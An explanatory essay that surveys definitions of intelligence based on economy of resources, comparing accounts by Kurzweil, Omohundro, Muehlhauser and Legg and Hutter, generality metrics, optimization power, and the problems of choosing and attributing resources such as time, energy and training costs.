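# Defining intelligence by economy of resources: what such definitions assume and what they leave out

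## Definitions of intelligence that count resources

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Most proposals describe it as some kind of success, such as solving problems, reaching goals or adapting to new surroundings. A smaller group also counts resources, so that a system is intelligent to the degree that it does many things well while using few of them. A resource is anything the system uses up or occupies in pursuing a goal, such as time, energy, memory, data or moves in a game.

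If two systems solve the same problems equally well and one costs a hundredth as much, definitions of intelligence differ on whether that one is more intelligent or only cheaper. Such comparisons now come up in practice, for example on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. A year before OpenAI released GPT-5.2, a score of 88 percent on ARC-AGI-1 cost roughly $4,500 per task, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, which describes the gains in efficiency since then as stark. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzles, plots performance against cost per task in its *Leaderboard* because it holds that true intelligence includes solving problems efficiently. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), by contrast, gives efficiency and cost only "instrumental value", meaning that they matter so far as they help an agent to do more things or to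 adapt to new ones.

Effectiveness is how fully a system reaches its goals, regardless of the resources it uses. Efficiency is how much it achieves for the resources it uses. The two systems are equally effective but differ a hundredfold in efficiency, so the dispute is over whether efficiency is part of intelligence or a separate property.

### Three short definitions

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as "the ability to use optimally limited resources including time to achieve goals", one of the seventy-odd definitions in Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Omohundro's *What is intelligence?* (2011) defines it as "the ability to solve problems using limited resources". Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarizes it in *What is Intelligence?* as "optimization power divided by resources used".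 Optimization power means an agent's power to shape the world according to its preferences, and dividing it by resources follows an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI.

All three definitions cover resources, effectiveness and range, which is the variety of things a system can accomplish. They lead to different judgments about the two systems, even though they look like paraphrases of one another.

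The definitions differ mostly in how they treat resources. Muehlhauser divides by the amount used, so the system that uses less scores a hundred times higher. Omohundro sets a cap because, with unlimited computation, a machine could do many tasks that seem to call for intelligence by simply trying every possibility. If both systems stay under the cap, his wording gives no reason to rank one above the other. Kurzweil's "optimally" points to a third standard, the best that anyone could do with a given stock of resources. By that standard, the system that uses more does badly if it wasted 99% of what it used, but it ties with the other if its hardware allowed nothing better.

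Omohundro considers effectiveness on precisely specified problems, such as proving theorems or designing faster computer hardware. He makes vaguer tasks precise by stating the effect they should have. For example, a comic story succeeds if it makes Fred laugh. Kurzweil refers to achieving goals but doesn't elaborate. Muehlhauser uses optimization power, which comes in degrees, as any quantity in a ratio must.

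Range, the variety of problems a system can solve, is the least developed part of these definitions. Kurzweil's and Omohundro's indicate it only with a plural noun, "goals" or "problems", so a chess program that used its time perfectly might count as intelligent. Muehlhauser is more explicit, and his full name for the concept is "efficient cross-domain optimization". *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* gives an example in which a bee builds hives but not dams, a beaver builds dams but not hives, and a human can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Muehlhauser admits that the formula is still vague. He suggests making it more precise by fixing a standard distribution of preferences and environments, weighted towards the ones people care about, and adding a penalty for resource use.

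### Four families of account

Most definitions of intelligence do not mention resources. Legg and Hutter found three features that recur across their collection of definitions: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. None of these features concerns resources, but a few definitions in the collection mention them. The psychologist George Stoddard lists "economy" among seven marks of intelligent activity, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum require finding an adequate solution rapidly in an immense space of possibilities, and David Poole requires appropriate choices given finite computation.

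The proposals that matter for the question of resources fall into four families:

- On a resource-minimisation account, using less makes a system more intelligent when achievement is equal; Muehlhauser's formula is one, and so is the definition in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper behind a later test from ARC Prize, where a highly intelligent system solves a task "while minimizing its resource usage".
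- On a resource-limitation account, intelligence is coping when knowledge and resources are insufficient, whether or not the system uses less; the computer scientist Pei Wang holds this view.
- An achievement-only account looks at how well and how widely a system succeeds and ignores what it uses, as in Legg and Hutter's own "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".
- On an informational account, intelligence consists in gaining, transforming or using information, usually towards a goal; Hideyuki Nakashima's "ability to process information properly in a complex environment" is an example.

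Kurzweil and Omohundro are harder to place, because "limited resources" can mean several things.

### Few resources and too few

A system may use few resources, have few resources, or succeed despite having too few for the task. Writers often treat these conditions as one, perhaps because a single case can meet all three, as when a pupil passes an exam with one pencil and not quite enough time.

Having few resources, using few, and having too few for the task are different conditions. A mathematician who has a supercomputer but settles a question with a short calculation by hand has large resources and uses almost none of them. A pocket calculator has few resources and uses few, but they are always enough because it accepts only sums that fit its display. A national weather service may run an enormous computer day and night and still be unable to work out everything relevant before the forecast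 is due.

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang worries about the case of the calculator. He calls resources sufficient when they are enough to run a procedure that solves the problem. Limited resources may well be enough, and a system can always keep them so by rejecting any problem that exceeds them. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he says that AI systems in general have limited resources that suffice for the goals they attempt, and that they do not attempt the rest. "Limited" is therefore a much weaker condition than "insufficient", and neither means that a system uses its resources sparingly.

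Muehlhauser's best-known argument for counting resources does not distinguish between having resources and using them. He imagines Bill Gates giving him ten billion dollars. He could then achieve his goals in many more environments, but he doubts that anyone would call him more intelligent, so he concludes that one should divide ability by the resources used. But if he leaves the money in the bank to draw on if needed, his ability grows while his use of resources does not, so his score rises. To avoid this result, he would have to count resources that an agent holds but does not use, or define ability so that unspent wealth adds nothing to it.

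### Definition, measure and explanation

A definition of intelligence specifies what the word applies to, a measure is a procedure that yields a number, and an explanation gives the causes that make a system intelligent. In a passage that Legg and Hutter include, the psychologist Hans Eysenck drew a similar distinction between intelligence A, the biological substrate; intelligence B, what shows in real-life behaviour; and intelligence C, the level of performance on tests.

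In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Chen (2026) points out in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that this definition leaves out animals, infants and anyone else who cannot take the test. It also ties intelligence to scores that have risen by roughly 5 to 25 points per generation. Many scholars doubt that intelligence itself has grown so fast, and their doubt makes sense only if intelligence is different from the test score.

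It is also easy to confuse a definition with a measure when counting resources. *ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, compute and risk as resources, then subsumes them all in a single measure, the number of moves a system needs to solve a new environment on first contact. Its designers call this choice "opinionated". A system that computed for a week between moves would score no worse for it, though time and compute are both on the list. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge. It separately gives three formal measures of gain per unit of a chosen resource, and does not present any of them as universal.

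Economy can also explain intelligence without defining it. Perhaps animals became clever because energy was scarce. Someone could accept that and still define intelligence by achievement alone, since the origin of intelligence doesn't determine how to define it.

### Information in bits

Data and memory count as resources, and informational accounts build the whole definition out of information, so the word needs a fixed sense. The standard one comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948. Information in his sense is a reduction of uncertainty, and the unit is the bit. Before a fair coin lands, heads and tails are equally likely; seeing it land removes that uncertainty, and this is one bit. For a coin that comes up heads with probability p, the uncertainty is

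H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

H is 1 bit when p is one half. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, H is about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" would usually be right. For a two-headed coin, H is zero, and watching it land yields no information. An observation can also yield information by removing only part of the uncertainty. If a witness who is right nine times in ten reports how a fair coin fell, the listener's uncertainty drops from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the report provides about 0.53 bits of information.

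The formula does not depend on whether the coin matters to anyone. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) illustrates this with a toy case in which one hidden bit determines which action keeps an agent in a viable state, and a second bit is irrelevant. One agent learns to store only the relevant bit, another stores both, and a third stores only the irrelevant one. They store one, two and one bits respectively, but hold one, one and zero bits of information about what matters. The paper also calculates the energy each agent needs to erase the bits its design must erase over eight rounds. At the physical minimum of energy per erasure, the totals are 16, 24 and 16 units.

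The first two agents choose correctly every time in training, but the first is more efficient. The agent that memorised noise is right only half the time, even though it uses exactly as much energy and stores exactly as many bits as the best agent. Djordjevic designed the example to produce this result, but it still supports his point that a figure for energy or bits does not define intelligence until someone specifies which information is useful. He scores capability and efficiency separately.

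### How to judge a working definition

No fact determines which of these definitions is correct. Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which summarises how people use a word, from a working definition, which proposes how they should use it. He judges working definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set them out in 1950 before defining probability. Carnap used the term "explication" for "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

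The new concept should stay close to ordinary usage. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but clearly wrong. The fit need not be perfect, since biologists were right to stop counting whales as fish. Wang adds that a definition must apply to an ordinary human being and should exclude a conventional sorting program, which most people would not call intelligent. Excluding the sorting program is a particular problem for resource-minimisation accounts, because a good one is always right and uses almost no resources. They can exclude it only by requiring an intelligent system to handle a wide range of problems.

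An exact definition should separate what is intelligent from what is not or, if intelligence is a matter of degree, help determine the degree, without relying on words as vague as "mind" or "thinking". "Resources" is nearly as vague until someone lists them. Muehlhauser defends starting with an imprecise definition because engineers made decades of progress on self-driving cars without settling what counted as one. This is fair advice on when to begin research, but it is less help to two people comparing two systems who disagree about whether the one that uses fewer resources is more intelligent.

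Carnap calls a concept fruitful if it figures in many general laws, and Wang wants it to guide research and design as well. Simplicity comes last and decides only between candidates that do about equally well otherwise. Achievement-only accounts are simpler because they have one condition fewer, so adding a resource condition is justified only if the definition then fits usage better, is more exact or is more fruitful.

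The criteria conflict, and Wang concedes that researchers will weigh them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* recounts an older objection to the whole method, Peter Strawson's complaint that replacing a concept with a sharper one is "to change the subject". Carnap answered that the vagueness of ordinary language had often created the problem in the first place. Strawson's complaint is relevant here because a person who defines intelligence as efficiency may simply have started talking about efficiency. The best check is how well the definition still fits the cases that people call intelligent.

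### The choices that follow

A definition of intelligence by economy must first define achievement, meaning what counts as acting effectively and over what range of actions. It must then specify the resources and the system boundary, which determines which parts, tools and past resource use belong to the system. For example, it must settle whether a student's years of schooling count towards the resources used to answer one exam question. Only then can achievement be weighed against resource use. One way is to set a weight, λ, which states how much achievement one unit of resource use outweighs. The definition also makes an assumption about what information the system already has, since a system that already holds the answer needs hardly any time or energy to produce it. Researchers can then compare the definition with informational accounts and examine whether people and brains show intelligence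 by economy. The last choice is whether to keep the resource condition at all, since it may make the definition less general by excluding or misranking cases that the concept should cover.

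## What counts as acting effectively across a wide range

An account of achievement has to settle what a system's range consists of and how much success in each part of it is worth.

### Movements and accomplishments

If "range of actions" means the number of different movements a system can make, a wide range does not make the system effective. Twenty presses on a pad with buttons for left, right, up and down allow 4²⁰ sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. A device that presses at random can produce any of them, as can a person steering through a maze, but only the person is likely to get out. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) rank an agent that acts at random lowest, leaving aside agents that actively try to do badly.

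A large repertoire of movements isn't necessary either. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale goes miles below the surface, and the human body can do neither. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that humans have still flown faster and dived deeper in vehicles they designed. Movements matter because of what they bring about, so a range has to consist of things at which a system can succeed or fail, and writers have used tasks, goals and environments for this.

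The easiest way to specify a range is to list tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades systems by the breadth of tasks they handle, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists five degrees of breadth, from one task, such as a single game, through a family of related tasks, such as board games, to every cognitive task that humans perform. But the length of a list depends on how its author divides the tasks. Chess is one task, or three if openings, middlegames and endgames count separately. A list can also miss what a system could learn to do. *If Anyone Builds It* compares Alice, who has memorised her routes to the shops and the office, with Beth, who has studied a map of the town. Alice may well be faster on her usual errands, and a list of only those errands would not show Beth's wider range.

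Goals can differ while everything else stays the same. Someone playing chess with a child may try to win, to draw, or to lose without the child noticing. A goal also needs its surroundings specified, because finding water is easy in a kitchen and hard in a desert.

Legg and Hutter therefore put the goal inside the environment. Their environment receives the agent's actions and returns observations and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, a good player notices after a while and switches. Changing the rule for paying the player also changes the environment, so a range of environments already includes a range of goals.

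### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter score an agent π by adding up its success in every environment μ, with a weight for each:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments (those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate) in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity.

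V is an expected reward because a good choice can turn out badly. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note after every yes. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will say yes, but this time the man shoots him. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Expected reward is higher for choices that tend to work, so luck of this kind has little effect on it.

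The timing of rewards also matters. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the explorer has 36 and the other agent has 90, and the explorer catches up only at round 640. Legg and Hutter leave the weighting of early and late rewards to the environment. Since the total reward cannot exceed 1, rewards must eventually shrink, and how fast they shrink determines how much an agent gains by exploring first.

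K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and full reward in it adds as much to an agent's score as full reward in about a million environments of complexity 30.

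Some environments must count more than others, because equal weight cannot be spread over infinitely many. Legg and Hutter chose weights that reward the use of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, for example, answer 10, although a polynomial that gives 58 fits the four numbers equally well.

The weighting favours agents that learn simple regularities almost anywhere over agents that excel at something complex. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a nearly perfect score for chess, but it does nothing else, and chess is complex enough to carry little weight. A crude learner that records which actions have brought reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. Legg and Hutter accept this because they want to measure general intelligence. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that performance in environments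 with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determines the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. There could still be something like 10³⁰ environments at or below that level, so the range is not narrow, but it is far from an even sample of everything computable.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Showing that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a shorter program that is still running will eventually halt and print the right answer. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the definition as "Not Feasible" because its range is everything computable. Legg and Hutter argue that a definition need not be a practical test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) provides an approximate test and reports that, in trials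 on randomly sampled programs, the agents its authors expected to be more intelligent scored higher.

The choice of reference machine is a more serious difficulty. A program's length depends on the universal computer that runs it. Changing the computer changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct weights that favour an environment which gives no further reward to any agent that departs from a chosen policy. By changing the weights in this way, they can bring AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score under the original weights, arbitrarily close to the minimum score, and any computable policy arbitrarily close to the maximum. They call the score "entirely subjective".

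Their weights are contrived, and the 2011 test gave sensible results with the first simple machine tried and with minor variants of it. Still, anyone using the formula must decide which environments matter. Muehlhauser's standard distribution would at least make that choice explicit. Human ability is not a neutral standard either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that there is no canonical distribution of tasks on which to measure it, and that people do well mainly on the tasks to which their surroundings have adapted them.

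### Capability and generality

Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity, which is different from difficulty. An environment can be very complex and still give full reward whatever the agent does. A single total also hides which tasks a system fails. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) object in *On the Measure of a Model* that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest.

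Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, deal with this by splitting general intelligence in two. Capability is how far up the scale of difficulty an agent's success extends, and generality is how consistently it succeeds on easier tasks before failing on harder ones. Let ψ(h) be the agent's average success on tasks of difficulty h. Then:

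- capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve of success against difficulty
- spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh
- generality: Γ = 1/S

M is larger when the agent's successes are on harder tasks. For a given capability Ψ, M is smallest when the agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. In that case 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite.

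Take ten tasks of difficulty 1 to 10, and let each fill one unit of the scale, so that task 1 covers the stretch from 0 to 1, task 2 the stretch from 1 to 2, and so on. Three agents each solve five of them:

| Tasks solved | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S | Generality Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| 1, 4, 5, 8, 10 | 5 | 25.5 | 5.10 | 0.20 |
| 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

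All three agents have the same capability, even though two of them solved the hardest task. Failing easier tasks lowers an agent's capability, so it equals the highest difficulty the agent can reach only if the agent also solves everything easier. The agent with infinite generality is also predictable, because anyone who knows that it solved task 5 knows that it can solve task 2.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to people, animals and machines. To compare tests they rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1, where 0 is typical of an agent whose success has nothing to do with difficulty. Some of their results:

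| Test | Subjects | Mean generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Perceptual mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Continuing letter series | 48 people, 12 machines | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising objects | people, macaques, neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |

In most of these tests, capability was a poor predictor of generality. On the mazes the two were almost unrelated, and about 13 percent of the people had negative generality, meaning they tended to fail on the easier mazes. On the letter series, two programs built around arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the humans, because they solved some hard series of that kind but missed simple series of other kinds. The exception was object recognition, where the two were correlated, but the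 researchers warn that the narrow range of difficulties may have produced the correlation.

Researchers concluded in 2021 that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. But there were exceptions, such as one benchmark on which simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

The results depend on how difficulty is measured. The researchers also examined 419 programs that sort iris flowers by species. When they rated a flower as difficult because similar flowers belonged to other species, generality tended to fall as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.32. When they instead used the number of conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the correlation for the same programs and flowers was 0.11. Hernández-Orallo (2018) notes in *I.G* that even switching to a logarithmic scale of difficulty would change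 an agent's measured capability.

Succeeding consistently across levels of difficulty does not guarantee variety either. A pupil who solves every arithmetic problem up to a certain level is perfectly general on an arithmetic test but may know nothing else. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead measures evenness across domains. It combines domain scores using a series of averages, from the ordinary mean, which lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, to the harmonic mean, which a single very low score drags down. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.5 and a harmonic mean of 0.18. A claim about wide range needs a check like this, or at least a varied set of tasks.

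### Optimization power

Optimization power, the numerator in Muehlhauser's formula, can be measured without a list of tasks. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, measures it by how rare the agent's outcome is. If f is the fraction of all possible outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the one it reaches, its optimization power is −log₂ f bits. An outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, since two of the eight are at least as good.

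A rare outcome can be easy to produce. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares two ways of writing ten million bits. If every bit must be the same, only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can produce one. If the bits must form a pleasant song, vastly more sequences qualify, so success scores lower, although the task is much harder. Yudkowsky answers that the first problem looks easy only to a mind that sees the shortcut, and that an agent guessing blindly would find it harder than the song. This is a fair defence of the measure, but it confirms that bits of rarity do not track how much thought an achievement took.

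The score also depends on which outcomes were possible and how likely each was by default. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observes that pressing a button that brings about the best possible world is as easy as pressing the one next to it that delivers a taco, yet the scores differ enormously. By contrast, an AI that only wants a coin not to land heads can score no more than about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a vast structure around the Sun to check that the coin is gone.

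In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky declines to equate intelligence with raw bits of optimization power in a single domain. The full formula also includes range and divides by resources.

### The fool with the bank password

Another commenter on the post imagines that the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. This gives him vastly more optimization power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. The case is awkward because his advantage comes from an action that he can think of and Einstein can't, rather than from strength or status.

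Requiring success in many domains would not exclude the fool, because money is useful in most of them. Varying the environment works better, because most other environments have no such bank and the password is useless there. A world with this bank and password also takes many bits to describe, so under any ordinary choice of reference machine it adds almost nothing to the fool's score in Legg and Hutter's sum, while his failures in simpler environments lower that score a great deal. An account based only on achievement can therefore rank him below Einstein without counting resources. The same reply works against Muehlhauser's argument from Bill Gates's ten billion dollars, provided the money is treated as part of the environment and not of the agent.

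An agent can also be intelligent without having power. As a further comment on the post points out, a brilliant program with plenty of sensors but no way to affect anything outside itself would have no optimization power. Optimization power measures what an agent brought about in the situation it was in. A judgment of intelligence also concerns what the agent would do in other situations, including ones where it had a means of acting or had lost its password.

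### Whether range presupposes limits

A musician who takes up five instruments will probably play each less well than if she had kept to one, because her practice time is limited. With unlimited time, she would not have to choose between breadth and depth. Talk of a wide range may therefore seem to assume limited resources already. Hernández-Orallo's 2018 report starts from this trade-off. If a limited agent must concentrate on some pockets of problems, a general intelligence with limited resources seems impossible. His solution is an agent that covers all tasks up to some difficulty and gives up the rest.

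Range in this sense depends on limits. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues often measure difficulty by what a task demands, such as the number of odours a rat must remember. An agent with no limits would solve tasks of every difficulty, so if the scale had no maximum, its capability, measured as the area under its curve, would have no finite value. One can instead rate a task's difficulty by how many other agents fail it. This avoids mentioning resources, but the scale then depends on those agents' limits.

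Legg and Hutter's formula does not need this assumption. K measures the length of a description, not how long the program takes to run, and the definition allows the agent unlimited computation. AIXI, the agent with the top score, never has to neglect chess to improve at music, because it weighs every environment and every possible future before each move, which no real computer could do.

AIXI's unlimited time and memory remove the trade-off between skills, but an agent that lacks information must still do worse in some environments to do better in others. Suppose that one environment rewards only agents whose first move is left, and another rewards only those whose first move is right. Before moving, AIXI cannot tell which environment it is in, and further computation won't help. It has to favour one, and the weights determine which.

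A definition by economy can avoid circularity by defining its range as a set of environments and then accounting for the resources an agent uses. If it defines the range by difficulty instead, and measures difficulty by the resources a task requires, it counts the same resources twice. An agent that spends ten hours on a ten-hour problem is credited for the problem's difficulty and penalized for the hours, so its score depends on how the definition weighs the two.

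## Which resources to count and whose costs they are

A definition of intelligence by economy needs a figure for cost. That figure assumes that the resources can be listed, compared with each other and attributed to a single system. It also assumes that they are scarce or costly, and that they count as costs given the system's goals. Each assumption fails in some cases, and a failure can change which of two systems counts as more intelligent.

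### What makes something a resource

*Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* (2015), a paper on the mathematics of resources, counts time and information as resources along with coal and water, because people can use them to produce something desirable. What is desirable depends on a person's goals, and so does whether a resource is worth saving. Time is the main thing a contestant in a crossword competition tries to save, but a passenger who does a crossword to get through a long flight gains nothing by finishing it in four minutes.

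Scarcity also depends on circumstances. Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens (2014), in *A mathematical theory of resources*, consider theories that divide whatever an agent might use into what is free in unlimited amounts and what is costly, and count only the costly part as a resource. If a compass and straightedge are free, a drawing of a circle and a square of equal area is valuable, because nobody can construct one with those tools. If a tool that marks off a length of exactly π is also free, anyone can draw the figure. Similarly, saving memory is useless on a machine with more memory than a program could ever fill, but on a cheap wristwatch it might determine whether the program runs at all.

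*Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) lists eight resources that AI systems often need: data, knowledge, software, hardware, human manipulation, computation, network facilities and time. The paper acknowledges that the boundaries between them are fuzzy. A labelled photograph is data, for example, but a person had to label it.

A list of resources can also omit the one that matters. *Complexity-Style Resources in Cryptography* (Blakey, 2013) describes a device that uses waves to factor a number n. The user sets the wavelength of one source to 2/n, which produces a pattern whose peaks represent pairs of whole numbers. Light from a second source crosses this pattern along a curve where the two numbers multiply to n. The darkest point on a sensor shows where the curve meets a peak, and its position gives a factor. The apparatus is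 the same size for every n and the waves always take the same time, so the time and space needed grow with n only because of the ordinary arithmetic done before and after.

This device would beat ordinary computers at factoring large numbers if only time and space counted. But it also needs precision, because the user must set the wavelength with an error smaller than 1/(n(n + ½)). That is about 0.004 for n = 15 and at most 10⁻¹⁹⁸ for a number of 100 digits, which nobody could achieve. Blakey argues that time and space are the only resources one needs to consider for standard digital computers, so a list of those two is enough for such machines. But a definition of intelligence has to cover animals, people and machines that nobody has built yet, and no one can be sure that a list of resources is complete for all of these.

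### How the choice of resource changes the ranking

Suppose two machines learn an unfamiliar kind of puzzle and reach the same level of skill. Machine A plans carefully on a slow, low-power chip, while machine B guesses quickly on a fast one. Their costs might look like this:

| Resource | Machine A | Machine B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | B |
| Energy | 20 watt-hours | 100 watt-hours | A |
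| Memory | 64 gigabytes | 2 gigabytes | B |
| Computation | 9 quadrillion operations | 3 quadrillion operations | B |
| Data | 3 practice puzzles | 500 practice puzzles | A |
| Moves | 40 | 6,000 | A |
| Money | $2.00 | $0.30 | B |

Time and energy depend heavily on hardware. Machine A might win on time if its program ran on a faster chip, even though it would solve puzzles the same way. Counting operations avoids this problem but ignores whether the operations can run at the same time. Data and moves reveal more about the method, and *ARC-AGI-3* counts moves. Money puts every resource on one scale, but at market prices. If the rent for A's chip fell by 90 percent, A would become cheaper than B, but it would be strange to say that A had become more intelligent.

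Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, found reversals like these in real systems. They compared designs of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. The Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training) at successive layers, so it has few parameters but still does a great deal of arithmetic. The Switch Transformer has an enormous number of parameters but uses only a small part of them on any input. The Universal Transformer therefore looked efficient by parameter count, and the Switch Transformer looked efficient by operation count or speed. But some networks need far fewer operations than others without being much faster, because fetching numbers from memory takes longer than multiplying them.

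Changing the resource counted does not always reverse a ranking. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested more than 20 language models small enough to run on personal devices, and divided their accuracy by power and, separately, by energy. Between 2023 and 2025, accuracy per watt improved 5.3-fold and accuracy per joule 18-fold. Accuracy per joule improved more because newer hardware finishes sooner as well as drawing less power, and watts do not measure how long a machine runs. The size of the improvement depended on the unit, but the models' relative ranking did not. This is a mild test, however, because power and energy are closely related.

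Comparing unlike resources also requires a rate of exchange, which Blakey shows is easy to manipulate. He treats the resource whose use grows fastest with problem size as the one that matters most. Someone could relabel memory so that 10 cells count as 2¹⁰, or 1,024, units, and memory might then overtake time without any change to the machine. Blakey prevents this by accepting only measures that can take every whole-number value, but his rule does not provide a conversion rate between seconds and memory cells.

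Martínez-Plumed and colleagues subtract costs from benefits where they know a user's preferences. But preferences differ: a large company may pay for much more computation to get a modest speed-up that is of little value to a researcher working alone. Without agreed preferences, one system still counts as better than another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Systems that no other system beats in this way form what economists call the Pareto front.

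Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied this method to DeepMind's Go programs, comparing strength of play, computation and reliance on human players. AlphaGo Zero beat the early AlphaGo Fan in all three respects. But a version between them, AlphaGo Lee, stayed on the Pareto front alongside AlphaGo Zero, so the method could not rank those two. AlphaZero was not on the front, but the researchers considered it a breakthrough because it also played chess and shogi, a range that a comparison of costs on one task leaves out.

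### Where the system ends

Adding up the resources a system uses requires deciding what counts as part of the system. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, report that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours of energy. A narrower method, close to the one used in most earlier studies, gives 0.10. The larger figure also includes the computers that host the AI chips, overhead such as cooling, and idle machines kept ready for surges and breakdowns. Neither figure includes training or the user's own device. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT prompt without saying what it included, so nobody can tell from these numbers which service uses less energy per prompt.

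Idle machines resemble the ten billion dollars that Muehlhauser imagined leaving in the bank, because they make a service more capable without working on the prompt. Tools raise a similar question about what to count. A student with a calculator can do long divisions in seconds. If we credit the student with the answers, we should count the calculator's memory and battery among the resources used; otherwise, we should credit the student only with pressing the keys.

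The resources that helpers use are easier to overlook because somebody else provides them. In *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025), a small AI model learns from demonstrations by a larger and more expensive one. The paper adds the price of the demonstrations to the small model's costs. Leaving it out would make the small model look far cheaper than it is. Some of the burden can also shift to users. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of automated call centres, which save companies wages but take up customers' time and try their patience.

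Inherited structure is the hardest case. A newborn child has a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. If we count all of that history as resources the child has used, every animal's total is enormous, and most of it is the same for all animals. If we count none of it, a machine's designers may ask why they should count the years they spent on its built-in knowledge. We can also count how much useful knowledge a system starts with and ignore the resources used to produce it.

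### How many tasks share the cost of learning

Training and stored knowledge cost a lot once and then make many tasks cheaper. Take a system that spends 1,000,000 units on learning and 1 unit on each task afterwards, and another that spends nothing on learning and 100 units on each task. After N tasks the first has spent 1,000,000 + N and the second 100N. The totals are equal when

N = 1,000,000 / (100 − 1) ≈ 10,101.

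| Tasks | Learns first | Never learns | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 100,000 | never learns |
| 10,101 | 1,010,101 | 1,010,100 | never learns, by 1 unit |
| 10,102 | 1,010,102 | 1,010,200 | learns first, by 98 units |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000,000 | learns first |

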